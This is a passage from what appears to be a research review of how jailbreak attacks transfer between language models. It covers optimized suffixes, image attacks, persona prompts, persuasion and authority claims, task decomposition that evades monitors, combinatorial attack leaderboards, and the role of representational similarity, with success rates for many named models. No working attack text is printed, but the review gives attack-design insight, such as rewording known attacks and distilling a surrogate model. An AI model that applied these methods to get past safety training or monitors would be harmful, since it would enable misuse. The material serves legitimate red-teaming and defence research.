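Huang and colleagues' method, IRIS, changes the objective in a different way. It penalizes activity along the refusal direction, so the search favors suffixes that disable refusal in general. It also replaces the stock phrase of agreement with an answer the source model gives when the researchers suppress its refusals directly. With these changes, the success rate of GCG suffixes made on Llama 3 rose from 2% to 22% on GPT-4o, from 0% to 30% on GPT-4 and from 20% to 86% on GPT-3.5.

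These suffixes contain no added plain-language instruction, so the gains are better evidence that the usual objective limits transfer. But again, success on the source model also rose, from 2% to 50% on Llama 3. The original suffixes had hardly worked on the model they were optimized on, so their failure on GPT-4o was unsurprising.

The highest IRIS success rate on GPT-4o, 76%, comes from a search that starts with a readable, handwritten prompt. That search reached 56% without the refusal penalty, so the handwritten prompt, rather than the optimization, accounts for much of its success. Even with the penalty, transfer remained uneven. GCG suffixes that succeeded 90% of the time on two Mistral models succeeded 8% of the time on Llama 2.

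### Turning unreadable suffixes into readable prompts

If an unreadable suffix contains a hidden idea, putting that idea into ordinary language should help it transfer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Deciphering the Chaos*. They gave a language model a harmful request and a suffix that had worked with that request, and asked what the suffix's fragments might mean. The model then rewrote the request and suffix as one normal paragraph. For example, one suffix contained fragments that seemed to concern tone and format, and the model turned these into explicit instructions about style.

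The team tested both forms on 200 requests and seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. Each attack got up to ten tries per request, using ten different suffixes for the unreadable version or ten translations for the readable one. The unreadable prompts succeeded 42.6% of the time on average and the translated ones 81.8%. Without any attack, the models answered 9.6% of the requests. On GPT-4o, translation raised success from 40.5% to 87.5%, but on GPT-3.5 it added only 4.5 points because the unreadable suffixes already worked 91.5% of the time.

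This is close to a direct test of form against content, and the equal number of tries makes it fairer than many comparisons. However, the translated version also combined two suffixes, which added 6.5 points, and reworded the harmful request before translating it, which added another 13.5. Without these additions, translation reached 61.8%, an advantage of about 19 points instead of 39.

Li and colleagues also chose their main suffix partly for its success against GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven targets. This could have inflated the translated version's results on that model, though it would have affected the other six less.

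A more serious problem is that the translating model might have supplied the idea itself. It received the harmful goal and instructions to write a prompt that would achieve it. The main experiments include no control in which the model receives a meaningless suffix, so they can't show how well it would have done with nothing to translate.

There is some evidence that the suffix contributed. With the same translator, success against GPT-4o-mini ranged from 25.5% to 65.5% across 25 suffixes. If the translator had ignored the suffixes, the results should have varied much less. PAIR, the rewriting attack that starts without a suffix, averaged 30.0% on the seven commercial models, and a related method called TAP averaged 46.5%. But these attacks also used different instructions, so they can't fully replace the missing control.

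In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues took two style instructions that had emerged from a translation and added them to other researchers' handwritten template. The template's success rate rose from 60.5% to 73.5% on GPT-4-Turbo and from 92.5% to 96.5% on GPT-3.5. At least in this case, a computer search had produced an idea that people could use outside the original string.

### Why image attacks rarely transfer

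Some models accept images as well as text, and an attacker can optimize an image's pixels much as they would a suffix. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 40 open models. Every optimized image broke the model it was made for across many different requests, but the images had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision component or a language model with the source model. Images optimized on eight models at once broke all eight but failed on the rest.

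These attacks were universal, but they transferred only between near-copies of a model. When two models differed only in some extra training data, an image that scored about 87.5% for harmful helpfulness on the source scored between 40% and 60% on the target, up from about 15% without optimization. Transfer also declined as the target received more training. Images optimized on eight close relatives of a target scored near the maximum on most targets, but few attackers would have that many near-copies of a commercial model.

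Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images may give the search too many options. A suffix of 20 tokens has roughly 10 to the power of 100 possible values, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels has roughly 10 to the power of 2 million. The search can therefore easily find an image that exploits the peculiarities of each source model. This would also explain why breaking eight models together took no longer than breaking one.

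In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation, based on where an attack enters the model. Two networks can give the same output for every input while arranging their internal numbers differently. An attack on the input then affects both equally, but a change to internal numbers that works in one network may do nothing useful in the other.

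The proof uses a simple network that computes *f*(*x*) = *w* · *φ*(*x*), where *φ*(*x*) is the internal representation of the input and *w* is a list of weights. Adding a change *δ* to the representation alters the output by *w* · *δ*. In a second network that computes the same function with its representation rotated by *Q*, the same *δ* alters the output by *w* · *Qδ*. If *δ* is the best attack on the first network and *Q* is a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second network is about √(2/(π*H*)) of the effect on the first. With 4,096 dimensions that is about 1.2%, and the output is as likely to move in the opposite direction as in the intended one.

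Real models differ by more than a rotation, but several experiments support the idea. Gupta and colleagues optimized "soft prompts", which are numbers fed straight into a language model in place of words. These attacks mostly failed on independently developed models. They did transfer between versions of one Llama 3 model that the researchers had fine-tuned on different data, which still had very similar internal representations. The soft prompts varied a lot in strength from one run to the next, so the failures are weaker evidence.

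Images count as inputs, but the models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested use an adapter to convert each image into internal numbers for the language model. Gupta and colleagues found that these numbers differed greatly between models. When they skipped the adapter and optimized the numbers it would have produced, the attack did transfer.

This account predicts that text suffixes transfer better than images, since every model reads the same text. In the same family of vision-language models, suffixes made on two models had success rates from 0% to 100% on 14 others, with some sign that a shared language model helped. The suffixes did transfer better than images, but not reliably.

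One possible reason is that the proof assumes two networks that respond identically to every input. Real models learn from similar text and probably respond most alike to ordinary language. A string of fragments that rarely appears in any model's training data could affect each model differently. This explanation would fit the benefit that Li and colleagues got from translation, although neither team tested it directly.

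## Do persona framing, authority claims and task decomposition work across chat models?

If models do respond most alike to ordinary language, readable attacks should transfer better than optimized suffixes. The Security Cube, in which Xu and colleagues compared 13 jailbreak methods, allows a partial check. They ran each method on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, with 200 harmful requests per model. In a separate transfer test, they took prompts made for four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B) and sent them unchanged to three open models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B). These are the results for eight of the methods:

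| Method | How it works | Average success on ten models | Concentration index | Transfer rate | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Written template plus optimized suffix | 58% | 0.16 | 43% | 0.46 |
| PAP | Persuasive rewording | 49% | 0.12 | 36% | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM | Rewording inside a harmless-looking task | 67% | 0.12 | 32% | 0.43 |
| ActorBreaker | Gradual steering over several turns | 61% | 0.11 | 31% | 0.62 |
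| PAIR | Repeated rewriting | 50% | 0.12 | 28% | 1.34 |
| DrAttack | Splitting a request and having the model reassemble it | 26% | 0.15 | 11% | 2.62 |
| GPTFuzzer | Altered versions of stock templates | 52% | 0.14 | 8% | 0.31 |
| CipherChat | Encoded requests | 27% | 0.16 | 4% | 0.14 |

Of the eight attacks, ActorBreaker succeeded most evenly across the ten models. Its concentration index was the closest to 0.10, the value for an attack that works equally often on every model.

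Persuasion and rewriting transferred fairly well, but LLM-Adaptive, which mixes strategy and string, had the highest transfer rate. It puts the request in a handwritten template and adds a suffix found by computer search. Xu and colleagues attribute its transfer to models' tendency to continue a reply that begins with agreement, which GCG also exploits. Getting a model to begin that way is a strategy that an attacker could word in many ways, even though the suffix itself is a string. The transfer test didn't include the template alone, so it is unclear how much the suffix helped on the new models, if at all.

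The persuasive prompts are also hard to classify, because a strategy produced them but each was sent to the new models word for word, as an attack string. The transfer rates therefore compare strings produced by different methods. They don't measure how well persuasion would have worked if the attacker had rewritten each prompt for its new target.

Readable text isn't enough for transfer. GPTFuzzer's prompts are readable, and the method succeeded 88% of the time on two of the source models, but its transfer rate was only 8%.

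Persuasion keeps a larger share of its success than LLM-Adaptive, with a transfer ratio of 0.90 against 0.46. But low success on one source model can inflate this average ratio, as it probably did for DrAttack, which worked on only 2.5% of requests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Persuasion also uses far fewer tokens. On Llama 3 8B, LLM-Adaptive used about 444,000 tokens per request, 32 times as many as the persuasion attack PAP.

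LLM-Adaptive's average combines success rates of 91% to 99% on six models with rates of 0% to 5% on the other four: Qwen2.5-Max, o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of these failures may depend on the requests. When Xu and colleagues tried a second set of requests that had little overlap with the first, LLM-Adaptive's success rate on Qwen2.5-Max rose from 0% to 74%, and ReNeLLM's rose from 0% to 66%. LLM-Adaptive still failed on o1-mini and succeeded on only 8% of requests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

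### Persona framing

A persona can make staying in character conflict with refusing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* that their personas made models much less likely to refuse, but hardly more likely to give a harmful answer.

The researchers started with 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films, with names and plot details removed. They improved these personas with a genetic algorithm over 40 rounds. In each round, a language model merged some personas and reworded others, and the program kept the 35 that led to the fewest refusals on 200 harmful requests. They then tested the best persona on other requests, including 520 from a standard set called AdvBench.

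On GPT-4o-mini, the persona reduced refusals on AdvBench from 98.7% to 1.3%, but the share of replies with harmful content only rose from 4.8% to 5.0%. The model usually changed the subject or answered harmlessly instead of refusing, so counting only refusals would have greatly overstated the jailbreak's success.

Personas were more useful in combination with PAP. Zhang and colleagues tested this with unchanged reuse, by trying the persona from GPT-4o-mini on three other models and a persona from GPT-4o on DeepSeek-V3:

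| Target model | Refusals, without and with the persona | Harmful answers, without and with the persona | Harmful answers to persuasive prompts, without and with the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2% → 1.5% | 3.7% → 4.8% | 54.6% → 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.6% → 24.6% | 0.2% → 9.6% | 59.8% → 80.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% → 87.5% | 4.6% → 5.6% | 49.3% → 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.7% → 62.7% | 1.9% → 3.3% | 48.9% → 63.6% |

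The persona alone barely worked on Llama 3.1 8B, which still refused 87.5% of requests. But adding the persona to persuasion gave a larger gain on this model than on any other. Testing strategies one at a time can therefore miss a weakness that appears when an attacker combines them.

The size of the combined effect is uncertain because two measures from the same judge moved in opposite directions. On GPT-4o, adding the persona evolved for that model to persuasion raised the share of harmful answers from 54.6% to 71.2% but lowered the average harm score from 3.30 to 3.14 on a 1-to-5 scale. The persona may have led to more answers that only just counted as harmful.

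This experiment also includes a rare test of whether a persona's effect depends on its exact wording. When GPT-4o paraphrased the evolved personas, the refusal rate rose from 1.3% to 30.2% on GPT-4o-mini and from 0.8% to 26.7% on GPT-4o. The paraphrases kept 70% to 74% of the original reduction in refusals, so most of the effect came from the personas' content.

But a persona's effect depends heavily on its content. Before the genetic algorithm changed the 35 personas, the best one reduced refusals to 47.5% on GPT-4o-mini but only to 93.7% on GPT-4o. A persona that did well on one model could do almost nothing on another from the same company. The persona that worked on both came from a long search, as an optimized suffix does, though it still worked when reworded.

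Personas can also fail when the operator warns the model about them. Zhang and colleagues added a short instruction not to readily adopt a bad persona. GPT-4o's refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 48.5%, but GPT-4o-mini's rose only from 1.3% to 5.0%. Companies have since replaced these models, so the numbers may not apply to the new ones.

### Authority claims and other persuasion

Research on authority claims grew out of broader work on persuasion. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues published a taxonomy of forty persuasion techniques and had a language model use them to reword harmful requests, a method now called PAP. In the Security Cube benchmark, PAP succeeded on 75% of requests on Qwen 2.5 7B but on 10% on o1-mini. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Xu and colleagues report 15% in their main results and 32% in an appendix on the same requests, so small differences between models in this benchmark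 deserve little weight.

PAP can't show that authority itself has an effect. Its prompts mix persuasion with general rewording, and a reworded request may succeed because it is longer, politer or vaguer. A controlled experiment has to change only the authority claim.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances, to test seven principles of persuasion from social psychology. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. In the authority test, both prompts described a scene with a famous scientist and a stranger, and differed only in which of the two asked the question. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle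 and prompt type, or 126,000 in total.

Compliance rose from 25% to 35% when the famous scientist asked, and from 35.3% to 51.3% across all seven persuasion principles. Each principle increased compliance on each of the three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. This is good evidence that persuasion can work on models from different companies, even when they reason before answering.

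Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn the effect from human text, in which people often defer to experts and do favors for friends. Training on human feedback may strengthen it by rewarding replies that seem polite and cooperative. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The reasoning of some models also included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them.

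The researchers measured the ten-point increase on requests about substances that the models sometimes helped with and sometimes didn't, because persuasion can't show an effect if the answer is always yes or always no. Persuasion may raise compliance much less for requests that models refuse every time. *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), their preliminary study of GPT-4o mini, found that persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%, but that model was weaker and one of the requests was just to insult the user.

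The experiment also tested only one kind of authority: a famous scientist in an imagined scene, who has expertise but no right to give the model orders. Someone who claims to be the system's administrator is claiming that right, and a model trained to rank operators above users may respond differently. Maple and colleagues found that authority was the best approach on two small models, but their finding doesn't distinguish between kinds of authority either, because a rewriting model chose the form of each claim.

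A persuasion strategy can also help with one model and backfire with another. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested a technique in which someone asks for too much, gets a refusal, and then asks for less. The smaller requests were for a mildly controversial opinion, such as which institution of a certain type deserved a particular criticism. Each of nine models got 60 of these smaller requests, ten times each, with and without the larger request first.

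| Model | Compliance when asked directly | Compliance after refusing a larger request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

The changes are too large to be noise, except for GPT-5 mini's. Capability doesn't explain them either, since the technique worked on Anthropic's largest models but backfired on the largest ones from OpenAI and Google. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied about equally often when Jordan asked directly, so the result can't be due to one refusing more readily than the other.

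Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven of Meincke and colleagues' principles made it more compliant, but in the other study, asking for too much first made it less compliant. It is therefore too broad to claim that persuasion works on Haiku or that persuasion transfers. Meincke and colleagues also warn that their effects varied a lot with how they worded each principle, and that their results aren't a ranking.

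The technique also failed on more serious requests. Jordan repeated the experiment on six models with requests from public benchmarks that each model sometimes refused. No model became significantly more compliant, and Claude Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 percentage points. Most of these requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code, whereas the original ones were only for an opinion. A strategy can thus transfer between two models for one type of request but not another.

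### Task decomposition

Decomposition exploits a different weakness: a model may have no reason to refuse any single part of a task.

Checking each part of a task separately may not be enough. Suppose a service has a million honest users and ten attackers, who split their task into five questions. If 1% of the honest users also ask each question, then 10,000 honest users and ten attackers will ask it. About one asker in a thousand is an attacker, so refusing to answer would mostly affect honest people.

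The combination of questions is much more revealing. If honest users chose their questions independently, the chance of one asking all five would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, so anyone who did would almost certainly be an attacker. In practice, a student of the subject might ask several of them. If one in a hundred of the honest people who ask the first question also ask the other four, 100 honest users will ask all five, compared with ten attackers. Asking all five is still a strong reason for a closer look, but not proof of bad intent.

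A safeguard can use this information only if it connects the questions, so checking each message separately isn't enough. Even a safeguard that checks whole conversations will miss a task that the attacker spreads over several conversations or accounts. If the attacker uses models from two companies, neither company has all the parts. The attacker could also leave the most suspicious part to a weaker model without safety training. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark of decomposition attacks on agents, includes only tasks that such a model couldn't complete alone, since otherwise the attacker wouldn't need to split them.

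*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) presents 1,165 simulated conversations for testing whether monitors can detect a harmful task that has been split into steps. Half are harmful and half are ordinary jobs with a similar number of steps, and they average about 30 messages. A harder version sometimes inserts a harmless exchange between two harmful steps. In 34 of the 582 harmful conversations, a rater found no concretely harmful action. A monitor that flags only clearly harmful individual messages would miss these even if it read the whole conversation.

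How well decomposition transfers between chat models depends heavily on what the attacker splits. DrAttack splits the wording of one request and has the model reassemble it, so the whole task still reaches the model in a single prompt. Its success rate in the Security Cube ranged from 49.5% on DeepSeek-V3 to 2.5% on o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the second set of requests, it succeeded 50% of the time on DeepSeek-V3, 24% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20% on o1-mini. The rates on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-mini were no lower than those on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B (20%) and Llama 3 8B (14%).

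ActorBreaker spreads its attack over as many as 20 turns and was far more consistent. It succeeded 53% of the time on o1-mini, 35.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 25% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, where LLM-Adaptive mostly failed. Xu and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which they say relies mainly on short exchanges and prepares models poorly for long ones. But ActorBreaker is only partly a decomposition attack, because it steers the conversation towards the harmful request and the model may produce the harmful content in one reply by the end. Its success is better evidence that multi-turn attacks work across models than that task decomposition does.

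More turns don't always help, either. In Jordan's experiment, asking one harmless factual question first made all nine models less likely to answer a controversial question on the same topic. When Meincke and colleagues first made an easier version of the same request, compliance rose from 47% to 83%, the largest effect among the seven principles they tested. The topics and models differed, so the comparison is loose, but what the attacker asks first probably matters more than the number of turns.

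Jordan also found that models refused 265 requests for instructions or other usable material, but answered 263 of them every time when the request was changed to ask for an explanation of the same topic. An explanation is usually much less dangerous than instructions, so this isn't a jailbreak. But it shows that users can learn a good deal about topics on which models refuse practical help, and an attacker who can divide a task into explanations can build on those answers.

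### Which components work most broadly?

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organization FAR.AI, tested combinations of techniques on newer models. They collected 67 attack components, mainly from papers and online communities:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example as a gap to fill in an invented document
- 21 additions, such as a persona, an appeal to false authority or invented examples of the model complying
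- 17 transformations, which encode the request or turn it into an image
- 6 fixed follow-up messages

A computer program generated 1,000 random combinations. An experienced attacker designed another 500, choosing additions and follow-ups that tended to work. Both sets used each core strategy about equally often. The team tried the combinations on requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one of these five domains.

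| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert made a universal attack about 12 times as likely on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. More of the expert's attacks also worked in three or more domains. The expert didn't tailor the combinations to any one model, so these results suggest that knowledge about attacks carries over between models. They don't measure how far it carries over, because the expert may have learned what works by testing earlier versions of these same models.

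Many of the 385 successful combinations are also similar to one another, because the expert kept reusing favorite components. When Timm and colleagues estimate what it would take to find a universal attack, they correct for this by comparing which components two combinations share. If two combinations have four components each and share three, their overlap is 3/5, because they contain five different components in total.

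The researchers measured each component's effect by taking the success rate of random combinations that included it and subtracting the rate of those that didn't. This works because the program chose most components independently of each other. In the expert's set, a component's effect would be hard to separate from the effects of the components it usually appeared with.

The expert's most frequent choices all raised success by this measure, while several components that the expert avoided had no effect or lowered it. The report also gives three examples of techniques that raised success consistently across Grok, Gemini and the five domains, and three whose effect varied with the model or domain. To avoid helping attackers, the public version numbers the components instead of naming them, so readers can't tell whether personas and false authority are among the techniques that worked consistently.

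Results varied widely by domain. Random combinations produced universal attacks in four of the five domains, but none for biology on either vulnerable model. The expert found ten universal attacks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5, while the other domains stayed about as vulnerable or became more so. Evidently, a developer can strengthen a model's defenses in one domain while the same techniques still work in the others.

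Expert attacks were more effective than random ones, but both mostly succeeded on the same combinations of model and domain. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten pairings of a vulnerable model with a domain by average success, once for random attacks and once for expert attacks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 combinations, as did their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Some combinations could still work, because when 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so that rate could leave 300,000 universal attacks. The test also excluded adaptive attackers, who are often more effective against strong defenses.

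The zeros may also reflect filters around the models. Timm and colleagues tested companies' developer products, which can include separate programs that screen requests and replies. A strategy might influence the model even when a filter blocks the result. Jordan's findings make this more plausible, because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol responded to a persuasion technique when the request was too mild for a filter to block.

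These tests, from July and August 2026, cover the newest models for which this kind of evidence exists. Based on the results, a well-known strategy in fixed wording is unlikely to reliably get dangerous help from the best-defended models. The same techniques still work on other models, and random search found a universal attack on Grok 4.5 for only about $58.

Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the published attacks before using them. They expected exact copies to do worse because companies block texts that circulate widely, and they state that the mechanism is what transfers. Their results fit this view, since old ideas in new wording worked on two current models. But the leaderboard doesn't compare the original attacks with the rewritten ones, so it can't show how much the rewriting helped.

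## Do different models fail on the same attacks?

Two models can refuse equally often but refuse different prompts. An attacker who has broken one model can try the same text on the next if models mostly fail on the same prompts, but has to search again for every target if each model has its own weak points.

### Strong attacks and similar models

Angell and colleagues looked for ways to predict which attacks would transfer. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their 10,329 prompts came from a benchmark that applies 33 types of attack to each of 313 harmful requests. They collected ten responses to each prompt from every model, about two million in total. A single response to each prompt would have been unreliable, because for nearly one prompt in five the judge gave one response the lowest possible score and another the highest.

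The researchers tried to predict success on a target model from the prompt's strength (its average score) on the source model and how similar the two models were.

To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions. A model represents each instruction as a point in a space with many dimensions. For every instruction, the researchers listed the 100 others whose points were closest, then checked how far two models' lists overlapped:

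similarity = neighbors on both lists / neighbors on at least one list

If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbors, their lists contain 150 different instructions, so the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Scores above 0.5, which require about 67 shared neighbors, were rare.

This measure works for models of different sizes because it depends only on which points are close together. Rotating all the points doesn't change the measure. This suits text attacks because, according to the proof by Gupta and colleagues, such a rotation doesn't affect them either.

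For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then calculated how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Each model in the pair served as the source once, and they averaged the two scores.

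No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC. Some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUROC, so attacks can transfer without much similarity. The relationship between similarity and AUROC was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 pairs. In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose.

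AUROC can be high even when few attacks transfer. If only 1% of prompts work on the target, but they are the strongest 1% on the source, the AUROC is 1. An attacker could then find the few successful prompts quickly by first trying those that were strongest on the source. Averaging the two directions hides cases where attacks transfer better one way than the other, as optimized suffixes do between Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

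Similarity could also be a proxy for another factor, since models from the same family tend to be more similar but may also share training data or learn from each other's outputs. At the talk, an audience member pointed out that a model would represent harmless instructions almost identically before and after refusal training, yet refuse very different requests. Angell accepted that such counterexamples were possible, but argued that finding any correlation using harmless instructions alone made the result more impressive.

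### Does similarity cause transfer?

To test this, Angell and colleagues made one model more similar to another and checked whether transfer increased. They used distillation, training "student" models to imitate "teacher" models' responses to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included the students' own refusals of harmful requests, because this kind of training can otherwise weaken a model's safeguards. The researchers never sent the teachers harmful requests during distillation, just as an attacker might avoid sending them to a commercial model for fear of a ban.

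Distillation raised similarity in all three pairs whose student and teacher came from different families. With Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which is like going from 44 shared neighbors in every 100 to 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Distilling one model into another from its own family had almost no effect on similarity.

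The researchers then took the benchmark prompts that were strong on the student and measured their average success on the teacher. This average rose after distillation for all three pairs, though only modestly for the smaller models.

Distillation changed only the student, and with it the selection of prompts that counted as strong. The prompts and the teacher stayed the same, so no attack had become better at breaking the teacher. In an example from Angell's talk, a persona template called AIM was very strong on Qwen 2.5 7B but weak on Llama 3.1 8B. After distillation from Llama, Qwen became much more resistant to AIM. When prompts like these drop out of the selection, the average success of the remaining prompts on Llama goes up. The student had become a better guide to what would work on the teacher, which would be useful to an attacker who wants to test prompts in private.

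In a second experiment, Angell and colleagues optimized new attack suffixes on each student before and after distillation, then tried them on the teacher. The suffixes made on the distilled students always transferred better. Angell described the improvement as marginal for the smallest pair and roughly 50% or more for the larger ones.

This is reasonable evidence that similarity contributes to transfer, but it comes from three pairs, one training setup and one method of making suffixes. A stronger test would also distill from an unrelated third model. If that improved transfer to the original target just as much, the extra training would explain the improvement better than similarity to the target.

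### Personas and ciphers

In the final version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) also report that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers, which encode or scramble the request. They suggest that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models. In the Security Cube results, encoded requests also transferred far less often than persuasive rewording.

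In the talk, Angell used "persona" broadly, for prompts that another model had rewritten to appeal to authority, claim an educational purpose or describe a hypothetical situation. Angell said optimized suffixes also transferred less well than personas.

Some ciphers probably fail because the model can't read them. Angell gives an example in which a request for malicious software had its vowels removed, and the model responded by explaining an ordinary tool for logging in to another computer. The judge would count this as a failed attack, even though the model's safety training didn't cause the failure. Small models are likely to have more trouble with ciphers, so the gap might be narrower among more capable ones.

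Not every persona transfers, either. AIM, one of the best-known persona templates, was highly effective on only three to six of the 20 models. The experiment tested AIM unchanged, so it can't show whether an attacker could have broken the other models by rewriting it for each one.

### The same training, run twice

Models from different companies differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why an attack works on one and not another. Chang, Kuo and colleagues tested 150 small models that help separate some of the causes. Each of the 25 datasets, called data recipes, is a collection of text with its own filtering and mixing. The two rounds of safety training for each pretrained model differed only in the order of the examples.

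The team sent every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, collected 20 responses to each, and recorded how often the model didn't refuse. They then compared these rates between models, prompt by prompt:

| What two models have in common | Correlation between their rates | Chance that a prompt that nearly always works on one also does on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 75.0% |
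| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

"Nearly always" means the model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time. The correlations are corrected for sampling noise but these percentages aren't, which is partly why even models from the same run agree only 75% of the time.

Repeating the pretraining lowered the correlation by 0.173, far more than the further 0.032 from changing the data as well. The order was the same for all 25 recipes.

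The researchers also repeated one pretraining run twice with the same random seed, so the model started from the same numbers and read the same data in the same order. The two repeats differed only in tiny variations in how the processors carried out the calculations, yet models from these repeats correlated at 0.851. That is much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on this data than to the 0.985 for models from a single run. A developer who kept every setting the same would therefore still get a model with somewhat different weaknesses.

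Each run's pattern of failures was distinctive enough to identify it. Chang, Kuo and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for its closest match among models from the other round of safety training. They found the right run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 random prompts. They had more trouble identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar run, succeeding for 24 of 50 models.

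The data did affect how often models failed. It accounted for about 49% of the variation in models' average failure rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety training, though these estimates are rough. Changing the data could therefore make a model safer overall with little effect on which attacks work best on it.

Attacks may transfer within a model family because many of the models descend from the same pretraining run or learn from one another. Models in a family often share data too, but that made little difference in these results. The first explanation would also fit the evidence on image attacks, which transferred only between near-copies of a model.

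Chang, Kuo and colleagues changed only the order of the safety examples. A real update may add new examples, training methods and filters, so a company's next update may not keep 98% of the old weaknesses.

### Templates, requests and pairings

Part of the agreement between any two models is unsurprising, because some requests are easy to refuse and some templates are strong almost everywhere. To remove this part, Chang, Kuo and colleagues used 1,212 prompts that combine 91 templates with 300 requests. They divided each model's failure rate on a prompt into four parts:

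failure rate = average + template strength + request difficulty + pairing

Suppose a model fails on 40% of attempts on average. A strong template might add 30 points and a request that the model is quick to refuse might subtract 20, which predicts a failure rate of 50%. If the model actually fails 80% of the time, the remaining 30 points come from the pairing, meaning that this template works unusually well with this request.

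On these prompts, the correlation between models from the same run was 0.210 higher than between models from different runs on the same data. When the researchers removed the effects of template strength and request difficulty, the gap grew to 0.525.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose template strength and request difficulty account for 60% of the variation between prompts and are the same in every model. Pairings account for the other 40%, and they correlate at 0.95 between models from the same run but at 0.45 between models from different runs. The overall correlations will be:

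- Same run: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98
- Different runs: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.78

Removing the first two parts leaves only the pairings and raises the gap from 0.20 to 0.50 (0.95 − 0.45). The models don't disagree more than before, but what they have in common no longer dilutes their disagreement.

An attacker can therefore rely more safely on a template's general strength and a request's general difficulty than on the success of one exact pairing of the two. This partly supports the idea that broader features of an attack transfer better than finished strings. But a template is still fixed text, and the experiment didn't test other wordings of the same strategy.

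The best template stayed the best in only 27% of pairs from different runs, while failure rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.811. These statistics measure different things, so they don't show that prompts transfer better than templates.

Attack success rates can correlate strongly between two models even when the best template differs. The correlation is calculated over every prompt, including the many that clearly work or clearly don't, whereas a tiny difference at the top can change which template is best. For example, if three templates succeed 80%, 78% and 20% of the time on one model and 77%, 79% and 22% on another, the correlation is above 0.99, but the best template is the first on one model and the second on the other.

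The statistics also have different baselines. Two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of about zero and would agree on the best of 91 templates about 1% of the time, so 27% agreement is high. The correlation is corrected for sampling noise, but the template figure isn't, and each template's score depends on only 5 to 24 prompts. A fair comparison would calculate the same statistic for templates and individual prompts, using the same 1,212 prompts and the same correction.

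Still, even a lead of more than 20 points on one model reversed on 8.9% of models from a different run on the same data, compared with 0.05% of models from the same run.

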